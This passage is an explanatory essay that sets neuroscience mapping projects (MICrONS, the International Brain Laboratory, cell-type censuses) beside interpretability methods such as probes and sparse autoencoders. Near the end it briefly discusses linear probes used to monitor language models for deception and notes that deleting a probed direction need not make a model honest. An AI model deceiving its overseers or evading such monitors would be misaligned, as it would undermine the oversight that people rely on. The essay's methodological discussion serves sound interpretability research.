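- Researchers knew what the circuit computed, and had rival or at least specific theories about how. They could say in advance which connections would count for or against each theory.
- The circuit was compact. The retina's answer needed two main kinds of cell, and the core of the compass needs only a few.
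- Recordings matched the wiring. In the retina they came from the same cells. In the fly they came from other animals, but biologists can recognise most of these cell types from one fly to the next.
- The structure repeated. Ganglion cells with different preferred directions follow the same rule, and so do the segments of the ring, so a pattern found in a few neurons explained many.

The fly's motion-detection circuit, which Lappalainen and colleagues simulated successfully, also meets all four. The worm has a compact nervous system, but that alone has not been enough. Most of its neurons are one of a kind or belong to a left-right pair, and for much of its behaviour nobody has a specific theory to test.

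In a language model, researchers don't have to match recordings to wiring, because both come from the same network. But researchers searching for unknown forms of deception don't start with a known computation, and the circuit, if there is one, may not be compact or repetitive.

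## What MICrONS gained by recording activity and wiring in one mouse

The retina study matched recordings to wiring for six ganglion cells. MICrONS attempted the same for tens of thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex, where nobody had an equally specific theory to test. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things such as "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" together with the firing of all its neurons. Bae and colleagues call their dataset a first draft of what Crick described.

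### A programme to improve machine learning

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid for MICrONS. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks* (2022) describes the goal as closing the gap between human analysts and pattern-recognition software by reverse-engineering the brain's algorithms. The announcement promised "a quantum leap in machine learning", according to Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015). Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reports a budget of $100 million for three teams.

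IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* names some of the skills IARPA wanted, such as learning a new category from a single example and working out what is in a scene. It also describes how participants would pose biological questions, answer them with experiments and use the answers to build better algorithms. The written plan put questions first, but "what algorithms does the cortex use?" is so broad that it excludes almost nothing, and the teams ended up mapping everything they could in one block of tissue.

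### From films to wiring

Before the wiring was mapped, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston recorded neurons in the mouse while it watched a screen. Its head was held still, but it could walk on a treadmill. Over about a week, the researchers made 14 calcium imaging scans at different places and depths, each lasting about 84 minutes. The screen mostly showed ten-second clips from films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes, and showed artificial patterns the rest of the time. Six of the clips appeared ten times in every scan so that the team could tell a neuron's reliable responses from noise. All the recorded neurons were excitatory, because only excitatory cells in this mouse made the glowing protein used for imaging.

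The team then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute in Seattle for slicing and electron microscopy. Software at Princeton traced more than 200,000 cells. A knife change during slicing split the block of tissue in two, and people have proofread the tracing only in the larger part, which contains about 65 percent of the sections.

To match the two datasets, experts marked 2,934 landmarks, which aligned the images to within 3.8 micrometres on average, less than the width of a cell body. Two automatic methods gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, more than the experts matched by hand. Where experts had also matched a neuron, their match was the same as the software's 89 percent of the time.

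Proofreading continues. Bae and colleagues report that an axon takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and that a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. At that rate, proofreading the axons of the roughly 82,600 remaining neurons would take roughly 300 to 3,000 person-years.

### How few neurons have both

The main study of how wiring relates to activity is *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, by Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025). They excluded one scan because the water under the microscope lens had run out for about 20 minutes, and accepted only the more certain matches.

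| Neurons | Number | Share of those recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 75,909 | 100% |
| Matched by hand to the wiring | 15,439 | 20% |
| Matched, after stricter checks | 13,952 | 18% |
| Also with a fully or partly proofread axon | 148 | 0.2% |
| Also with a fully proofread axon | 84 | 0.1% |

Only about one recorded neuron in 900 has both a match and a fully proofread axon. Dendrites need much less correction, so the map shows a cell's inputs fairly well, but only if somebody has traced the axons they come from. The 148 neurons are about 1 percent of the 13,952 matched neurons, so about 99 percent of the possible connections within the matched group are unchecked. A chain of two connections needs two proofread axons. If the team had picked neurons at random, it could have checked only about one possible chain in 9,000. It improved the odds by choosing neurons in clusters and adding nine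 because they received input from others. Even so, nobody can yet follow a computation through this circuit as the fly researchers did.

Other users of the data have the same problem. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) begins with 15,434 matched neurons but limits its analysis to the proofread ones.

Even "fully proofread" axons can be incomplete. In the median axon of this group, proofreaders could not follow 43 percent of the endings to a natural stop, excluding those that left the block. Some pairs that look unconnected must therefore be connected. Ding and colleagues reason that this makes their estimates conservative, because it mixes true partners into the comparison group. That is right if the missing connections follow the same rule as the ones they found.

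The sample is still much larger than that of an earlier study of this kind, which traced connections among 29 neurons with known preferences, using 1,000 synapses marked by hand. In MICrONS, 94 proofread excitatory axons alone have 69,962 synapses onto 20,112 neurons.

### A digital twin of the recorded neurons

One minute of repeated film is too little to describe what a neuron responds to. The team therefore trained an artificial network, its "digital twin", to predict each neuron's response to any video. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, explain how it works:

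1. A large network, the core, converts the video into visual features. The team trained it on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice, then froze it.
2. Smaller networks correct for where this mouse is looking, how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are.
3. Each neuron gets a location on the screen and a list of 512 weights, one for each feature.

The predicted response of neuron *i* is then

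*r*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*,*k*) × *f*(*k*, *p*(*i*))

where *f*(*k*, *p*(*i*)) is the strength of feature *k* at the neuron's location *p*(*i*), and *w*(*i*,*k*) is its weight. The weights describe what the neuron responds to, and the location describes where.

Wang and colleagues scored the twin by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. On films not used to train the twin, the median neuron in the MICrONS mouse scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the scan. Without the shared core, the range was 0.48 to 0.65.

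For each of four other mice, the team trained a model on natural videos only, then tested it on still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and other artificial patterns. Models with the shared core scored above 0.55 on the striped patches after 16 minutes of training video, while models without it needed more than an hour. In a further test, the twin's estimate of a neuron's preferred angle was typically within 7 degrees of the measured one for the 43 percent of neurons with a reasonably clear preference.

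This is impressive generalisation, and the method did not need a wiring diagram. But all of these mice were watching a screen with their heads fixed, so the tests don't show how well a twin would predict the same neurons in a mouse using its vision to do something.

The 512 weights also contain some information about anatomy. Using only the weights, a simple classifier correctly picked a neuron's cell type from 11 excitatory types 32 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. That is far too inaccurate to replace looking at the cell.

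### Whether similar neurons connect

Since the 1940s, theorists have proposed that neurons active together tend to become connected. Small studies had found this "like-to-like" pattern in mouse visual cortex, mostly within a single layer of the primary area. But neurons that respond to similar things may also lie near each other, so they could connect more often just because their branches have more chances to meet.

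A dense map can separate the two explanations. For each of the 148 neurons, Ding and colleagues compared the cells it connects to with near misses, whose dendrites pass within 5 micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. A third group consisted of cells in the same region that its axon never approaches. They measured the similarity of two neurons mainly by the correlation between their responses to films. Leaving out adjustments for brain area and for the individual sending neuron, their statistical model is

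log(expected synapses) = log(*L*) + *b*₀ + *b*₁ × similarity

*L* is the length of dendrite that runs close to the axon. If proximity alone determined the wiring, *b*₁ would be zero. It was positive within the primary visual area, within the higher areas, and for connections between them in both directions. Axons also tended to run alongside the dendrites of similar neurons, so the preference for similar neurons appears both in where an axon goes and in which nearby cells it connects to.

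The rule describes a weak tendency, and someone who knew exactly what two neurons respond to would still be very bad at guessing whether they connect. Within the primary area, an axon makes on average one synapse for every 0.9 millimetres of nearby dendrite, so even similar neurons usually pass without connecting. Similar neurons also have larger synapses, but the reported correlation is only 0.032, which would explain about 0.1 percent of the variation in size. The very strong statistical significance reported for the same result would need a correlation of about 0.12 across the 6,608 connected pairs, and even that would explain only about 1 percent.

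Two findings go beyond the older studies. A neuron's axon tends to run near cells that respond to the same part of the screen as the neuron does, but among the cells the axon passes, only similarity in what they respond to, not where, makes a synapse more likely. In three of the four types of pathway, cells that receive input from the same neuron also resemble each other more than the like-to-like rule predicts.

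MICrONS did not reproduce an earlier finding that neurons in the upper layers of the primary area connect more if they prefer similar angles. Connected pairs in MICrONS preferred similar angles, but so did unconnected pairs. Ding and colleagues suspect that this patch of cortex has an unusually large share of neurons with the same preference. A reanalysis by Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, supports this. It found that 28 percent of the primary-area neurons with a clear preference fall into a single one of eight equal ranges of angle, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from an even spread. Because all the wiring comes from one place in one mouse, local peculiarities can hide a general rule or be mistaken for one.

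To find out what like-to-like wiring might be for, Ding and colleagues trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits. The trained network developed a like-to-like tendency about as weak as the mouse's, and removing like-to-like connections harmed the network more than removing equally strong random ones. This makes it plausible that the pattern is useful to the mouse, but nobody has tested this by removing such connections from a mouse.

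### The risk of using a model as data

The similarities in this analysis mostly came from the digital twin, because Ding and colleagues had direct recordings of only six clips for the MICrONS mouse. In three other mice, they measured correlations from 30 repeated clips as a benchmark, and a twin came closer to that benchmark than direct recordings of six clips did.

The twin represents every neuron with the same 512 features. If two neurons respond to something the core never learned, the twin can only represent them with those features, which may make them look more alike than they are. It also tends to place neurons' preferred locations closer to the centre of the screen than traditional measurements do, though Ding and colleagues think its estimates may be more realistic. The team excluded neurons that responded unreliably or that the twin predicted poorly. This removed nearly a fifth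 of the receiving cells, so the rule applies to neurons that respond to films in ways the twin can capture.

Ding and colleagues repeated the main analyses with the original recordings and found the same like-to-like pattern, which is strong evidence that the twin did not create it. The separation of "what" from "where" is less certain because it depends on how the twin divides up each neuron's response, and that division can't be checked as directly against the recordings.

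Later studies that use the twin can have the same problem. Lässig trained a network to infer what each neuron responds to from only a table of correlations among 512 neurons. With recorded responses, its average error for preferred angle was 25 degrees, compared with 41 for the best constant guess. With the twin's responses, the error fell to 20. The correct angles came from recordings in both cases, so this seems to be a real benefit of removing noise. For location on the screen, the share of variation explained rose from 0.23 to 0.48, but the "correct" locations also came from the twin, so part of that improvement could reflect consistency among the twin's own outputs.

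### What inhibitory cells target

The findings about inhibitory cells depend on the wiring alone, so they avoid this risk. Many neuroscientists had thought that inhibitory cells connect to almost everything nearby. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* (Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues, 2024) mapped more than 70,000 synapses made by all the inhibitory neurons in a column of 1,352 cells spanning every layer of the cortex. Many of these neurons favoured particular types of excitatory cell over others mixed in among them. Different inhibitory types often shared a target, some contacting the area around its cell body and others its outer dendrites. The team also found a new class of inhibitory cell that specialises in inhibiting basket cells, which are themselves inhibitory.

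An outside group at Blue Brain also found specific inhibition in the MICrONS wiring (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024, *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*). Blue Brain had earlier had to guess most of the connections in its simulated rat cortex.

MICrONS recorded activity only from excitatory cells, so it can't show whether an inhibitory cell's targets depend on what it responds to. *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex* (Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study designed for that question, recorded one type of inhibitory cell in living mice and measured its connections. It found that these cells most strongly inhibit the neurons that strongly excite them and respond to similar stimuli.

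### What machine learning got out of it

IARPA reports that in mid-2019 the programme demonstrated a "neurally informed" algorithm that beat the state of the art, and that the final algorithms coped better with noise in difficult images. The first claim probably refers to work like *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), in which Li, Brendel and colleagues showed photographs to mice and calculated how similarly visual cortex responded to the two images in each of millions of pairs. They then trained image classifiers with a penalty for representing the images differently from the mice. The classifiers became more robust to noise and to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network.

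*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) points out that shuffled mouse data did not give the same benefit, so the improvement came from something in the responses and not just from adding a penalty. The study found a similar benefit with recordings from monkeys. Neither the mouse work nor the monkey work used a wiring diagram, and MICrONS did not release its first public map of the cubic millimetre until June 2021.

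More recent work does use the wiring map, including *BioNIC* (2026), which draws on it to design an image classifier. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues used data from nearly 12,000 matched neurons to set up small networks, then trained them on three simple decision tasks. One of the best versions averaged 98.5, 88 and 95.1 percent correct, while several versions with less biological data stayed near chance on two of the tasks. Most of the gain came from basing the starting weights on correlations between the neurons' activity. Placing the units at the real neurons' positions helped further. A measure based partly on anatomical connections made the smallest and least consistent difference.

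The benefit also survived when Shakiba and colleagues shuffled which neuron's weights went to which location, but it shrank when they redrew the individual weights at random from the same distribution. So the networks seem to benefit from the overall pattern of correlations, without needing the exact arrangement that MICrONS recorded. Better starting weights for small networks are also far from being a new learning algorithm.

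MICrONS has so far failed by its original standard. The leap in machine learning after 2015 came from larger networks and more training data. The project has gained much more from AI than it has contributed, since neural networks traced the cells, found the synapses and made the twin possible. MICrONS succeeded as neuroscience because it built a resource that outside groups already use and tested a wiring rule over a much wider range than anyone had before. IARPA might reasonably have asked in 2015 how a wiring diagram would lead to a learning algorithm, since a single map of dead tissue doesn't show how connections change as an animal learns.

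### What interpretability researchers could copy

The central idea of MICrONS was to measure structure and function in one specimen. Interpretability researchers can already measure both in any model whose weights they hold, so Ding and colleagues' methods are more useful to them than that idea.

The near-miss comparison is the best example. An attribution graph may show a strong link between two features, but they could look related only because they often appear in the same texts. Researchers could compare strongly linked pairs with weakly linked pairs that are active together just as often. If strong links are no better than weak ones at predicting the effect of changing one feature, the links add little to knowing which features occur together. Shared activity is a more natural control than distance here because language models have no axons that must reach their targets.

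Researchers who study a transcoder in place of the original model could also repeat their main results on the model's own activations, as Ding and colleagues did with their recordings. They could train a transcoder on ordinary prose and test it on computer code or an unfamiliar language, much as Wang and colleagues trained their model on films and tested it on stripes and dots. These checks would take far less work than they did in mice.

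## What the brain-wide map of decision-making shows

The MICrONS mouse watched films and had no decision to make, so its recordings couldn't show which neurons helped it choose. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) took a middle course between mapping everything and studying one circuit, giving every mouse the same simple decision and recording across the whole brain while the mouse made it. The IBL's founding statement, *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience* (Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues, 2017), set out a plan to standardise one behaviour, coordinate recordings across the brain and use theory to interpret them. Its signatories included Zachary Mainen, Michael Häusser and Alexandre Pouget, who had called in 2016 for collaborations around a single brain function.

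### One small decision

The mouse faces a screen with its head clamped still and its front paws on a Lego wheel. A striped patch appears on the left or right, and the mouse has a minute to bring it to the centre by turning the wheel. It gets a drop of water if it succeeds, and a burst of noise and a short wait if it turns the wrong way. The patch ranges from full contrast to invisible. After 90 trials evenly balanced between left and right, the patch appears on one side 80 percent of the time for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then the bias switches to the other side without warning.

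This design separates expectation, stimulus, choice and reward, which usually occur together. Before the patch appears, the mouse can expect it on one side but can't yet see it. The same faint patch can appear in a left-heavy or a right-heavy block, so the expectation can change while the image stays the same. Mice get about a fifth of the trials wrong, so their choices don't always match the stimulus. The reward comes only after the choice.

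When the patch is invisible, mice can beat chance only by using recent history. They got 58.7 percent of these trials right. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) calculated that a simulated player would get 61.1 percent if it tracked the odds as well as possible and chose each side in proportion to them. The mice were therefore using the blocks, though not perfectly.

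Twelve laboratories recorded from 139 mice with 699 Neuropixels probes, inserted on a grid covering 279 brain areas. The reported total of 621,733 neurons includes many clusters of cells that the software could not separate. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, 75,708 met the criteria for well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses use 62,857 of these from 201 regions. The map reaches nearly every region, as the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) states, but the well-isolated neurons from all 139 mice equal only about 0.1 percent of the neurons in one mouse's brain.

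### Whether laboratories could reproduce one another's recordings

The collaboration tested whether different laboratories could reproduce the same mouse behaviour before it recorded any brain activity. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021), seven laboratories trained 140 mice and obtained very similar results. Pouget recalls in the Simons Foundation's *How Do Our Brains Make Decisions?* (2025) that many colleagues had thought this impossible. The teams had to match everything from the equipment to the mice's food.

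In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025) had ten laboratories aim a probe at the same spot in the brain, along a path through visual cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus. They made 121 recordings and kept 82. They excluded 18 because of hardware failures or missing anatomical data, 16 because of poor signals, and five because the mice did too few trials.

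Probes entered the brain an average of 0.36 millimetres from the planned point, and some missed their deeper targets. Basic measurements still agreed well across laboratories. A classifier using features such as firing rate and the number of neurons found could identify which brain region a recording came from but not which laboratory had made it.

The laboratories agreed less about what the neurons responded to. In visual cortex, the share of neurons that responded to the patch differed significantly between laboratories, because all four mice in one laboratory had unusually high shares. In part of the thalamus, one laboratory found no average change in firing when the mouse moved, while another found a large and consistent change. Neuroscientists often use results like these to argue that a region has a particular function, but a single laboratory's result deserves some caution because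 teams with the same equipment and protocol can disagree.

### Four analyses and what they found

The IBL analysed the recordings in four ways, because each can miss things that another would find.

- Decoding trains a program to guess, say, which side the patch was on from the activity of a region's neurons, then tests it on other trials. It can detect a signal that only a few neurons carry. But the patch's side, the mouse's choice and the block are correlated, so a region that encodes only the choice could let the program guess the patch.
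- Single-neuron tests compare trials that differ in one respect, such as the side of the patch, when the choice and the block are the same. This removes the confusion, but it can miss a weak signal spread over many neurons.
- Population trajectories treat a region's average activity as a point that moves through a space with one dimension per neuron. The distance between the paths for left and right trials shows how strongly the region distinguishes them, and when.
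- Encoding models work in the other direction and predict each neuron's activity from the events of the trial. Researchers then remove one event from the model and see how much worse the prediction becomes.

| Signal | When the researchers looked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 milliseconds after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, most often in visual areas |
| Choice | Last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, with the strongest signals in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum |
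| Wheel speed | From just before the movement until a second after it began | 163 of 201 regions |
| Reward or error | First 200 milliseconds after feedback | Nearly every region |
| Expected side | Between trials, before the patch appeared | 73 of 242 regions |

The visual signal travelled roughly as textbooks describe. It reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and primary visual cortex after about 42. Parts of the midbrain and hindbrain responded at 100 to 120 milliseconds, and their activity also reflected the coming choice. The hindbrain result is a good reason to record from the whole brain, since most research on such decisions had concentrated on the cortex, the basal ganglia and the midbrain.

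How widespread a signal appears depends partly on the method. Findling and colleagues found 40 regions that significantly encode the side of the patch, while the trajectory analysis, which pools neurons from every mouse, found 104. Although task signals are widespread, the International Brain Laboratory estimates that they account for only about 5 percent of the variation in neural activity.

### False correlations from slow drift

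Probes shift slightly in the brain during a session, so a neuron's recorded firing rate can rise or fall slowly for reasons unrelated to the task. The mouse's expectation also changes slowly, because a block lasts about 50 trials on average. Two slowly changing quantities are often correlated by chance. Standard statistical tests treat each trial as independent, so they can give a significant result even when the two are unrelated.

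To find out how much drift alone could achieve, Findling and colleagues simulated sessions. They used the task's own random rules to generate new sequences of left and right patches, worked out what a mouse should have expected in each, and tried to decode those expectations from the real recordings. The mouse never saw these sequences, so any success had to be spurious. A session counted only if its real score beat 95 percent of the simulated ones, and the team reported

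corrected *R*² = *R*²(real session) − median *R*²(simulated sessions)

In one recording of 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, correcting for chance lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.28, a drop of one fifth.

Simulation is harder for things the mouse controls. For choices, the team needed a model of how mice choose. The best one assumes that the mouse's estimate *p* that the patch will appear on the right changes after every trial:

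*p*(next) = (1 − *α*) × *p* + *α* × *c*

where *c* is 1 if the mouse has just chosen right and 0 if it chose left. A typical *α* is about 0.18, so three right choices in a row would raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.72. Mice seem to base their expectations on what they did more than on what they saw. For wheel speed, nobody had a good enough model, so the IBL borrowed real wheel movements from other sessions. These "imposters" could be decoded surprisingly well, because mice tend to speed up and slow down in similar ways. A test against shuffled data would have credited the neurons with that success.

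The result for expectation holds up under these controls. Of 242 regions, 73 passed the test, compared with about 12 expected by chance. After Findling and colleagues added calcium imaging and a strict correction for testing many regions, 58 remained. They include primary visual cortex and the visual thalamus, an early stage on the path from the eye.

### Distributed decisions or widespread movement

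Pouget had not expected this. He told the Simons Foundation that he used to think "It would be crazy to inject a prior in the sensory data", because an animal would start to believe its own expectations. Anne Churchland, another founder, suggests in The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once* that the brain may process decisions more in parallel than neuroscientists had thought. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) gives this idea some support. In mice that had learned to report changes in an ambiguous picture, the researchers found small groups of neurons in most brain areas that added up the evidence over time.

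But movement and arousal also affect activity almost everywhere. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* notes that walking flies show far more neural activity than walking requires. The IBL concedes that its reward signal may mostly reflect licking, since it rose and fell in time with the tongue, about ten times a second. The expectation signal could also reflect movement if mice lean or look towards the side they expect.

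Findling and colleagues used video to test whether posture could explain the neural signal. In 38 percent of the sessions they examined, they could decode the expected side from the mouse's body alone, so the concern was justified. They then subtracted the part of the expectation that the video predicted and tried to decode the rest from neurons. Recordings that had predicted the full expectation well also predicted the remainder well (a correlation of 0.89). Eye position did not explain the signal in the visual areas either. These results are strong evidence against a simple postural explanation, though they can't exclude muscle tension or other changes that the cameras missed.

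They also reply to people who would call the signal "attention" or "motor preparation". They care less about the name than about the signal's properties. It predicts the mouse's choices, especially when the patch is invisible, and it reflects the last five or six choices rather than only the latest. That is a fair answer to a dispute about words, but it doesn't show that each region uses the signal, because a copy sent from elsewhere would have the same properties. Pouget himself thinks the expectation is probably computed in the prefrontal cortex and then communicated to the rest of the brain. Long Ding of the University of Pennsylvania, who was not involved, asked The Transmitter, "where is it actually used for the next decision, for learning?"

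### What happens when researchers silence a region

The best evidence on whether the brain uses this activity comes from a similar wheel task. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) used a laser to silence 52 sites across the surface of the cortex, one at a time. Just before a mouse moved, activity rose almost everywhere they recorded, most of all in the primary motor and touch areas. Yet silencing those areas did not make mice less likely to move, and silencing primary motor cortex only made them turn the wheel more slowly. Mice became biased toward left or right only when the silenced site was in visual cortex or one frontal area, where activity reflected the patch. The effect at each site was proportional to how well its activity indicated the patch's side.

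In this task, decodable visual signals were a good guide to which areas the mouse needed, but decodable movement signals were a poor one. Zatka-Haas and colleagues also built a model of the mouse's choices from recordings alone, and it predicted the effects of silencing the visual and frontal areas. That prediction is much better evidence that the mouse uses a signal than decoding by itself.

The experiment does not rule out distributed computation. Other areas may have compensated for the silenced one, or the brain may use a movement signal so widespread that losing one site makes little difference. The laser also reached only the cortex, while the IBL found its strongest choice signals deeper in the brain. The experiment did not test expectation either. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* comes closer to doing so, because silencing the same frontal area in a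 different task made mice less likely to persist with earlier choices. That suggests at least one region uses information about past actions, but it provides little evidence about the visual thalamus.

The areas that matter also change with the task. In *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation*, silencing auditory cortex made mice respond less to sounds, and silencing the whisker areas made them respond less to whisker touches. Frontal areas mattered for both. A map of one visual decision can't show which regions other decisions need, however many neurons it includes.

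### Probes in language models

Interpretability researchers have the same problem with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Probes can often read a concept from many layers. This may be partly because each layer adds to a running internal state, so information from one layer can stay readable in later layers whether or not anything uses it.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered the broader category a concept belongs to from the activity of each of four language models, with accuracy from about 0.5 to 0.9. They then used the directions they had found to try to change the words each model predicted. This worked fairly well in two Llama models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions only weakly affected the output, even where the categories were reasonably easy to decode.

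The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count from the activity for the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing that activity did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activity for those parts did affect the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from it. Someone using probes to choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layer.

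*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two good ways to check a probe's results. Control tasks give words random labels to measure how much the probe can memorise. Removal tests delete the direction the probe has found and measure the change in the model's performance. The IBL's simulated sessions suggest that the random labels in control tasks should vary as slowly as the real ones. Neighbouring words in a document share a topic and a style, so a probe trained on a few long documents could succeed for the same reason that drift produced misleading results in the standard tests.

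Whether a model uses the direction a probe reads matters more for some purposes than for others. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use probes to monitor models for deception and other problems. A deception probe could be useful for monitoring even if the direction it reads only correlates with deception. But if the model doesn't use that direction, deleting it won't make the model honest.

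### What the collaboration had to organise

The IBL's best decision was probably to record at one shared location in every mouse. This took up only about one probe insertion in five, and without it nobody could have told whether a difference between two regions came from the regions themselves or from the laboratories that recorded them. The reproducibility team also mixed its own recordings with other groups', 100 in total, and had three people score their quality without knowing where each came from. The scores did not differ systematically between the sources.

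The recordings took six years, and postdoctoral researchers spent much of that time on work that would not give them the first-author papers they needed for a permanent job. The collaboration decides by a vote in which a single objection blocks a proposal. This protects members better than the Human Brain Project's three-person committee did, but it presumably slows the work.

The data are open, and outside researchers have begun to use them. *BrainWideBench* (2026) tests whether models of neural activity transfer from one animal to another, and it uses these data largely because every laboratory had followed the same protocol. The Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025) also offers outside teams help from the IBL's central engineers.

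Interpretability teams could easily adopt the practice of recording from a shared location, since they can already work on identical copies of a model. Before tracing a new behaviour, each team could run its method on the same few prompts in the same open model and publish the result. Teams could also have people judge feature labels without knowing which method produced them.

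## Whether cell types and learned features are real units

Checking that a feature's label fits its examples doesn't show that the model has any such part. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in AI. Sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal experiments can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Programs that sort brain cells into types can go wrong in a similar way, because they can divide data into groups even when the data vary smoothly.

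A cell type or learned feature is more believable as a real unit if repeated studies find it again, if other methods find it too, if it predicts new data, and if changing it has the effect its label implies.

### How a cell census is made

Most large censuses sort cells by the genes they use. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, but each cell makes RNA copies of only some of them, so its RNA is a good clue to its type.

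1. Separate. Technicians break a piece of brain into single cells. Human tissue usually comes frozen from donors who have died, and freezing damages cells, so they use only the nuclei.
2. Sequence. They attach a different DNA tag to the RNA from each cell and read all of it together. Software then uses the tags to count each cell's copies of each gene.
3. Cluster. A program treats every cell as a point in a space with one dimension per gene, and groups the points that lie close together.
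4. Split. The program divides each group again, and stops when the parts no longer differ in enough genes. The result is a hierarchy that runs from broad classes down to fine clusters.

In 2023 Zizhen Yao and colleagues at the Allen Institute sequenced about seven million cells from mouse brains and kept the roughly four million that passed quality checks. They sorted these into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. That year Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than three million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three human donors. They found 461 clusters, which they divided into 3,313 subclusters.

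A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so it would be odd if it had fewer kinds. The totals partly reflect the fact that the two teams sampled tissue differently and chose their own rules for when to stop splitting cells into finer types.

### How well cell types hold up

The broad divisions between cell types are solid. In a 2021 study of mouse motor cortex, Yao and colleagues combined data from more than 500,000 cells that several laboratories had processed in different ways, and found about 56 types of neuron reliably across the methods. Trygve Bakken and colleagues compared the same region in humans, marmosets and mice. They found roughly 90 to 130 clusters in each species but could match only 45 types across all three. Some of the unmatched clusters probably reflect real differences between species, and others may exist because the software split one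 species' cells arbitrarily.

Evidence from cell shape and electrical behaviour also supports the upper levels of the hierarchy better than the lower ones. Federico Scala and colleagues recorded the electrical behaviour of more than 1,300 neurons in mouse motor cortex, extracted each cell's RNA, and reconstructed the shapes of many of the cells. The main families of neuron differed clearly in shape and electrical behaviour. Within a family, neighbouring genetic types blended into one another, often without a clear boundary.

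Activity in living mice shows a similar pattern. Stéphane Bugeon and colleagues recorded inhibitory neurons in visual cortex, then identified 35 genetic subtypes among them. Responses to pictures differed significantly only between the five broadest groups. The subtypes did differ in how much they responded to the mouse's alertness, but a cell's position along a single genetic gradient predicted most of this variation. The position is therefore more useful than the subtype's name for predicting how a cell responds to alertness.

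Wiring is the toughest test of repeatability, because researchers can look for the same types in a second animal. When Philipp Schlegel and colleagues labelled the FlyWire brain in 2024, they could not reliably find about a third of the cell types that other researchers had proposed from the hemibrain map of a different fly. They therefore proposed defining a type more strictly, as a group of cells that resemble cells in a different brain more than they resemble any other cell in their own. This is a good rule because it makes repeatability part of the definition, and it would be easy to apply to language models.

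### Why larger dictionaries split features

The clusters in a census depend partly on a stopping rule, and an SAE's features depend partly on the size of its dictionary. In its simplest form, an SAE learns by making this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*(*i*)

Here *x* is the model's activity, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and *f*(*i*) is how strongly feature *i* is active, which can't be negative. The reconstruction is a constant plus the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its strength. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

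This objective can favour features that the model doesn't use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes, each as a separate direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. A dictionary with six entries can learn one for each colour and each shape. To reconstruct a blue square, it activates "blue" and "square", each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*.

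A dictionary with nine entries can learn one entry for each combination. Its "blue square" entry points halfway between the blue and square directions and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41*λ*. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the second scores better because its penalty is smaller. The single "blue" feature has split into blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, although the network has not changed.

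Features in real dictionaries also split. In 2023, Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

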